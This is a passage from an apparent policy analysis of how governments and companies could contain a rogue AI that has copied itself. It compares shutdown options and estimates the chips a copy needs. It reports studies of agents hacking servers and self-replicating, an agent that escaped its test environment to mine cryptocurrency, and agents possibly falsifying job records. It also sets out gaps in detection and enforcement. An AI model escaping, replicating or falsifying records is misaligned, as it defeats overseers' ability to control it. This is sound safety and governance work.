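| Developer's own sites | Compute limits | Too slow | Very low for a finished model | Low | Developer |
| Developer's own sites | Site shutdown | Minutes, or weeks through a court | High if no copy has left | Customers lose the model | Developer or court |
| Developer's own sites | Cutting the sites' links | Hours | Contains the AI but leaves it running | Customers lose the model | Developer or carriers |
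| Rented chips | Compute limits | Act before the rental | Partial | Delays for honest customers | Cloud firms |
| Rented chips | Closing accounts | Minutes for each known account | High for known accounts, none for others | Low | Every cloud firm involved |
| Rented chips | Cutting cloud firms' links | Hours | Contains the copies but leaves them running | Severe | Cloud firms and carriers |
| Scattered machines | Compute limits | Years | Very low | Low | Chipmaking countries |
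| Scattered machines | Switching off each machine | Weeks or months | Low | Moderate | Thousands of owners |
| Scattered machines | Global internet shutdown | Hours at best | Partial, and copies keep running | Extreme | Backbone companies and most governments |
| Open weights or uncooperative country | Compute limits | Years | Limit the number of copies | Trade retaliation | Chipmaking countries |
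| Open weights or uncooperative country | Site shutdown | Fast only by attack | High for one site, none for downloaded weights | Possible war | Host government |
| Open weights or uncooperative country | Disconnecting the country | Hours to days | Partial, and copies keep running | Severe within that country | Carriers in many other countries |

### A training run that has not started

An internet shutdown would do almost nothing to stop a planned training run, which could continue without outside connections. A regulator can prevent the run, and the emergency that might follow, by refusing permission in advance, unless the run is small enough to escape notice.

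Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing violations in monitored data centres, getting all new chips into those data centres, and finding chips already hidden elsewhere. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. Satellites can reliably pick out sites of about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, because so many chips need cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel. A hundred H100s would fit in a 12-metre container cooled by ordinary air conditioning.

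The evidence for the 10-megawatt figure is thin. It comes from one image classifier, which found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better, and think a government that concealed a site might hide between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s.

At 40 per cent of full speed, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days, 10²⁵ in a month and 10²⁷ in eight years. Satellites could therefore help considerably in enforcing a cap of 10²⁷, the level set by two of the four cap proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, but they would be little help with MIRI's cap of 10²⁴. The looser cap is easier to enforce partly because it allows much larger training runs, up to 50 times the estimated size of GPT-4's.

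A developer who already has a capable model can also improve on it without a large training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes two methods, fine-tuning and distillation. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, and typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original computation. At 1 per cent, fine-tuning a model the size of GPT-4 would take 1,000 H100s about six days, at a site too small for satellites to pick out. Distillation is training a new model to imitate a stronger one, and takes much less computation than reaching the same ability from scratch. A cap can prevent either only if governments adopt it before anyone has trained the capable model.

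### A model that runs only at its developer's sites

Switching off the developer's machines would stop the AI itself, which an internet shutdown would not. A willing developer could do this in minutes. If the developer refused, officials might have to go through the slower steps that Colgan and colleagues describe, which end in a court order or a power cut. Customers would lose the model, and IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* warns that some critical services may rely on it. Losing the model would still do much less harm than losing payments, telephones and email along with it.

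Koopmanschap and Barten treat complete shutdown as the last resort that makes monitoring reliable. They assume an agreement under which all AI chips are in monitored facilities, where the operator can cut the power to every chip in a building from one point. Nobody has built such a system, and they don't analyze the legal obstacles.

A developer that keeps track of its own chips might notice trouble early. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting a loss of control from public information, describes a hypothetical agent inside a laboratory that gathers extra computing power over several weeks through requests that look legitimate, and also copies itself to an outside cloud. Until the first copy leaves, the developer can stop the agent by switching off its machines.

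A smaller incident makes the scenario more believable. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that scientists linked to the Chinese company Alibaba described an experimental agent that left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. Mining uses a lot of computing power, so a developer that matched every running job to a person who could explain it would have a good chance of noticing the mining. An agent might falsify the job records, so the developer should also check them against a record the agent cannot easily change, such as readings from a separate electricity meter.

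The developer also has to know that no copy of the AI has left the sites. If one has, switching them off might remove most of the AI's computing power but would not end the emergency.

### The hardware that one copy needs

Suppose an escaped model has a trillion weights stored at one byte each, which takes 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs 13 of them. MIRI's draft agreement would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, so it would not cover this cluster.

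Real models are close to this example. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues ran a model with 122 billion weights on two H100s. Its files took up about 119 gigabytes. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, has 744 billion weights and takes up more than a terabyte, according to *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* (Tom's Hardware).

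The number of chips needed depends on how many bytes each weight takes up. At two bytes each, the trillion-weight model would need 25 H100s, which is closer to the "few dozen" that Sastry and colleagues gave for a leading model. At half a byte each, it would need only seven but would lose some accuracy. Newer chips also have more memory. Eight H200s, with 141 gigabytes each, could hold the model at one byte per weight, and they would count as only eight H100-equivalents because the H200 calculates no faster than the H100. A limit on calculating speed will therefore apply to fewer running copies as chips gain memory.

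MIRI chose its 16-chip limit mainly to prevent training. A cluster of 13 H100s would need about six years for a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, but it can still be adequate for running a large model that has already been trained.

Its speed would depend mostly on memory. To write each fragment of text, the chips have to read all the weights. Each H100 would hold about 77 gigabytes of them and can read roughly 3,350 gigabytes a second, so a fragment would take at least 23 milliseconds. The copy could write at most 43 fragments a second, or about 30 words. (Many models use only some of their weights for each fragment, which makes them faster but does not reduce the memory they need.)

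Several agents can share one set of weights, but each needs memory for the text it is working on. The 13 chips have only 40 gigabytes left for this. A cluster of 16 has 280 gigabytes left, so it could serve 28 agents at about the same speed if each needs 10 gigabytes. The table extends this example, using Air and colleagues' price of $5 to $8 an hour for two rented H100s.

| Agents at once | H100s needed | Power before cooling | Rental cost a day |
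|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 17 kilowatts | $800 to $1,200 |
| 28 | 16 | 20 kilowatts | $1,000 to $1,500 |
| 1,000 | 576 | 730 kilowatts | $35,000 to $55,000 |
| 1 million | 570,000 | 730 megawatts | $34 million to $55 million |

To write ten times as fast, an agent would need its weights divided among at least ten times as many H100s, so that each chip had a tenth as much to read. Limits on compute could therefore seriously hinder a rogue AI that needed a million fast agents, but could hardly prevent one that needed only 28 from finding somewhere to run.

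### Copies on rented chips

If a rogue AI rents chips from a known cloud company, the company can close its account without affecting other customers. This is the most practical substitute for an internet shutdown once an AI has left its developer's computers. It is faster and does almost no collateral harm, but it works only on accounts that somebody has identified.

A cloud company owns the machines it rents out and can stop them whoever pays, so Anthony Aguirre goes too far when he says nobody could turn off an AI running on rented machines. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of new technology, argues in Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* that the AI would be paying for the service itself or the people paying would not know it was there. He is right, though, that a company has little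 reason to investigate a customer who pays on time and looks normal.

Stricter checks on customers would help only if an AI could not pass them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models on simplified versions of tasks such as passing a financial company's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best models of 2025 were strongest at obtaining money and compute. Online identity checks therefore look like a weak barrier, and cloud companies might need to meet customers in person before renting them more than a few dozen chips.

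Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends in IT Brew that companies give their AI agents credentials that expire, so the agents cannot run forever. Cloud companies could end large rentals of computing power every month unless a person they have verified renews them. An AI with a human accomplice, or one hidden in a real company's account, could still keep renting.

Closing the accounts would require cooperation between companies that may be competitors. In one of Air and colleagues' experiments, an AI agent started on a machine in Canada and copied itself in turn to machines in the United States, Finland and India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction. The researchers had rented the four machines from three companies, so stopping all the copies would have meant reaching all three before the next copy appeared. Air and colleagues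 cite a median of ten days for organisations to detect an intrusion, so a rogue AI could have days to copy itself before anyone noticed.

Cloud companies could prepare by agreeing on emergency contacts and on a way to close linked accounts at the same time. Disconnecting whole cloud companies from the network would avoid having to search for the accounts, but it would also cut off the banks, shops and public services that use those companies.

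### Can an AI spread its copies?

In 2024 METR described "rogue replication" as a distinct threat, in which AI agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. Nobody had yet shown a model carrying out the whole process. Air and colleagues report that the leading developers later gave it less weight in their safety policies. OpenAI moved autonomous replication to a research category that no longer delays a model's release, and in 2026 Anthropic removed it from the abilities that trigger one of its stricter levels of protection.

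On 11 of AISI's tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. They still had trouble installing themselves on new machines and keeping access to them. AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an AI would have to complete many steps without anyone noticing. If an AI had a 60 per cent chance of completing each of four independent stages and could not retry, it would complete all four only about 13 per cent of the time.

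Air and colleagues at Palisade Research then tested the stages together. An agent had to break into a server, copy a model and its software there, and get the copy to answer questions. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, did this in 81 per cent of the attempts it did not refuse. Claude Opus 4, from nine months earlier, had managed 6 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33 per cent of the attempts it did not refuse, but it refused more than half the time, so it succeeded in about 15 per cent overall.

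These commercial models could not access their own weights, so they copied an open-weight model instead. Qwen3.6-27B, a small open-weight model, copied itself in 33 per cent of the attempts it did not refuse. It ran on a single A100, an older Nvidia chip that costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. Each server had one simple weakness and none of the usual defences, the researchers told the agent which server to attack, and the server already had suitable chips. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding easy-to-breach servers with such chips, because only a small share of servers on the internet have them.

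Anthropic's experiments, published on 12 October 2026, tested whether an AI could run without data centres. According to Tom's Hardware, the researchers ran a model with 26 billion weights across 15 television boxes costing about $825 in total. It wrote 0.39 fragments of text a second, about 110 times slower than the 13 H100s in the example above. At that speed, writing 1,000 fragments would take 43 minutes.

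In a separate test, GLM-5.2 spread software to all eight simulated devices in four out of five trials, and to seven of them in the other. It was far too big to copy itself onto the devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on each one. None of the other open-weight models completed the task without GLM-5.2's help. At present, then, models small enough to fit on household devices cannot spread reliably.

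Anthropic expects small models to close the gap soon, and they could replicate on their own by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. The forecast extrapolates from simplified tests in which researchers had removed some security barriers. Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* notes that nobody has shown a rogue AI spreading by itself across real household devices.

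The choice of response depends heavily on how fast copies spread. Anthropic thinks copies on household devices might take days to double. If they doubled every three days, one copy would become about 1,000 in a month. Air and colleagues' agents needed 30 to 60 minutes to make each copy, and if copies doubled every hour, there could be 1,000 in ten hours. That would require many vulnerable servers with suitable chips, so the spread would probably slow well before then.

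Limits on compute would do almost nothing against copies on television boxes, because no government could register or license every such device. Switching the boxes off one at a time would mean reaching thousands of owners, many of whom would not know anything was wrong. Of the three measures, only a global internet shutdown would affect all the copies at once, but they could start to spread again when the network returned.

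If the copies were spreading slowly, governments would have better options than a shutdown. Manufacturers could send out repairs for the weakness the AI was using, and internet providers could disconnect infected households. An internet shutdown would block those repairs. Jason Rebholz of the security company Evoke Security told IT Brew that existing defences still work against AI attacks, though the attacks will come faster. He advises companies to control their own agents and keep other people's out. That is sensible, but it would help less against a fast spread, because defenders might not identify the weakness within ten hours.

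### Would a shortage of chips confine a rogue AI?

Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun considers it "completely unrealistic" that today's most capable models could keep reappearing around the world, because they need massive data centres just to run. He told Gulf News that very little of the world's computing infrastructure could host them, and told CBS News that an AI would need human help to obtain much more of it. Kevin Hamlen, a security researcher at the University of Texas at Dallas, expects criminals to become a serious danger only once they have enough dedicated computing power for long enough.

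Aguirre expects an AI to rent hardware, hack into someone else's, or find money to pay for more. Air and colleagues' results support him on the cost. They spent a dollar or two an hour running a model that could copy itself. Renting sixteen H100s would cost $40 to $64 an hour, which an AI might earn or steal.

Thickstun's claim about data centres is too strong. Developers need massive sites to serve millions of customers, but a single copy of a trillion-weight model would run on two eight-chip servers. He also said he would change his view if there were evidence that models could replicate on other systems. Air and colleagues had published such evidence in May, though they used smaller models and easy targets.

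Chip scarcity is more likely to prevent very large numbers of agents from running. On the assumptions above, a million agents would need more than half a million H100s, and an AI could hardly take over that many without their owners noticing. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work to identify the owners of all but about a million chips.

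A rogue AI could get more chips than that figure by also renting or breaking into chips whose owners are well known. But the million unidentified chips may not all be available to it, because most presumably belong to companies that use them and would want them back.

Once governments knew about a rogue AI, they could keep most new chips away from it, and its share of the world's computing power would shrink as legitimate buyers installed better ones. This might help in a conflict that lasted for years, but not in the first few days.

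The two sides need to settle how many agents it would take to cause a disaster, and nobody has good evidence on that. Thickstun was answering a question about taking over the whole internet, but Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told CBS News that an attack could be a disaster without reaching that far. The break-in at Hugging Face in July showed that agents can do damage, but those agents ran on OpenAI's own machines, so it is little evidence of whether agents could pay for or seize computing power themselves. If a few dozen agents could disable a country's hospitals, a shortage of chips would offer little protection.

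### Open weights and uncooperative countries

Neither limits on compute nor an internet shutdown would delete the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. *Small models, big threats* (2026) points out that Apple's MacBooks, which anyone can buy without an export licence, have enough computing power to run many advanced models. Some of the agents in Air and colleagues' experiments chose to download the weights they needed from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the machine they were on. Removing a dangerous model from public sites would take away that convenient source but would not affect existing copies, so the useful time to act is before a developer publishes the weights.

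The government of an uncooperative country could switch off the machines but will not. NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help* reports that Helen Toner, the former board member, who now heads a research centre at Georgetown University, doubts that any single kill switch would be enough. She thinks emergency shutdowns would solve some problems but not all, partly because some systems run on computing power outside American jurisdiction.

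Export controls could reduce the number of countries where this might become a large problem, although *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that buyers without the best chips may use more of the weaker ones instead. The controls would do much less about a single copy, since almost any government could obtain two servers. They would do nothing about the chips already in China, which has some of the world's largest clusters.

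Other countries could shut down a site without the host country's consent only by sabotaging or attacking it, which MIRI's draft agreement would sometimes allow. Doing so to a nuclear power could start a war more destructive than the incident that prompted it.

The advantage of network disconnection here is that other countries could attempt it without the host's permission. Their carriers could stop exchanging traffic with the host's networks and disconnect the cables at their own end. If the host produced 1 per cent of world output and lost 10 per cent of its economic activity, the cost would be about $330 million a day, a hundredth of the cost of a global shutdown with the same percentage loss.

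Outsiders would find it hard to cut a country off from the internet completely. Iran's shutdown had gaps even though its government controlled the main gateway. Outsiders would have no such gateway, and one neighbour that kept its links open could carry the AI's traffic to everyone else.

The host government might have good reason to cooperate, since a rogue AI would threaten it too. It might refuse because it did not believe the warning, or because it suspected a rival of inventing an emergency to get its best data centre closed. It would be more likely to act on evidence its own experts could check, such as the network addresses of the machines involved and records of their attacks. Governments could agree in advance on what evidence to exchange and who would receive it, which requires much less trust than letting a rival inspect their data centres.
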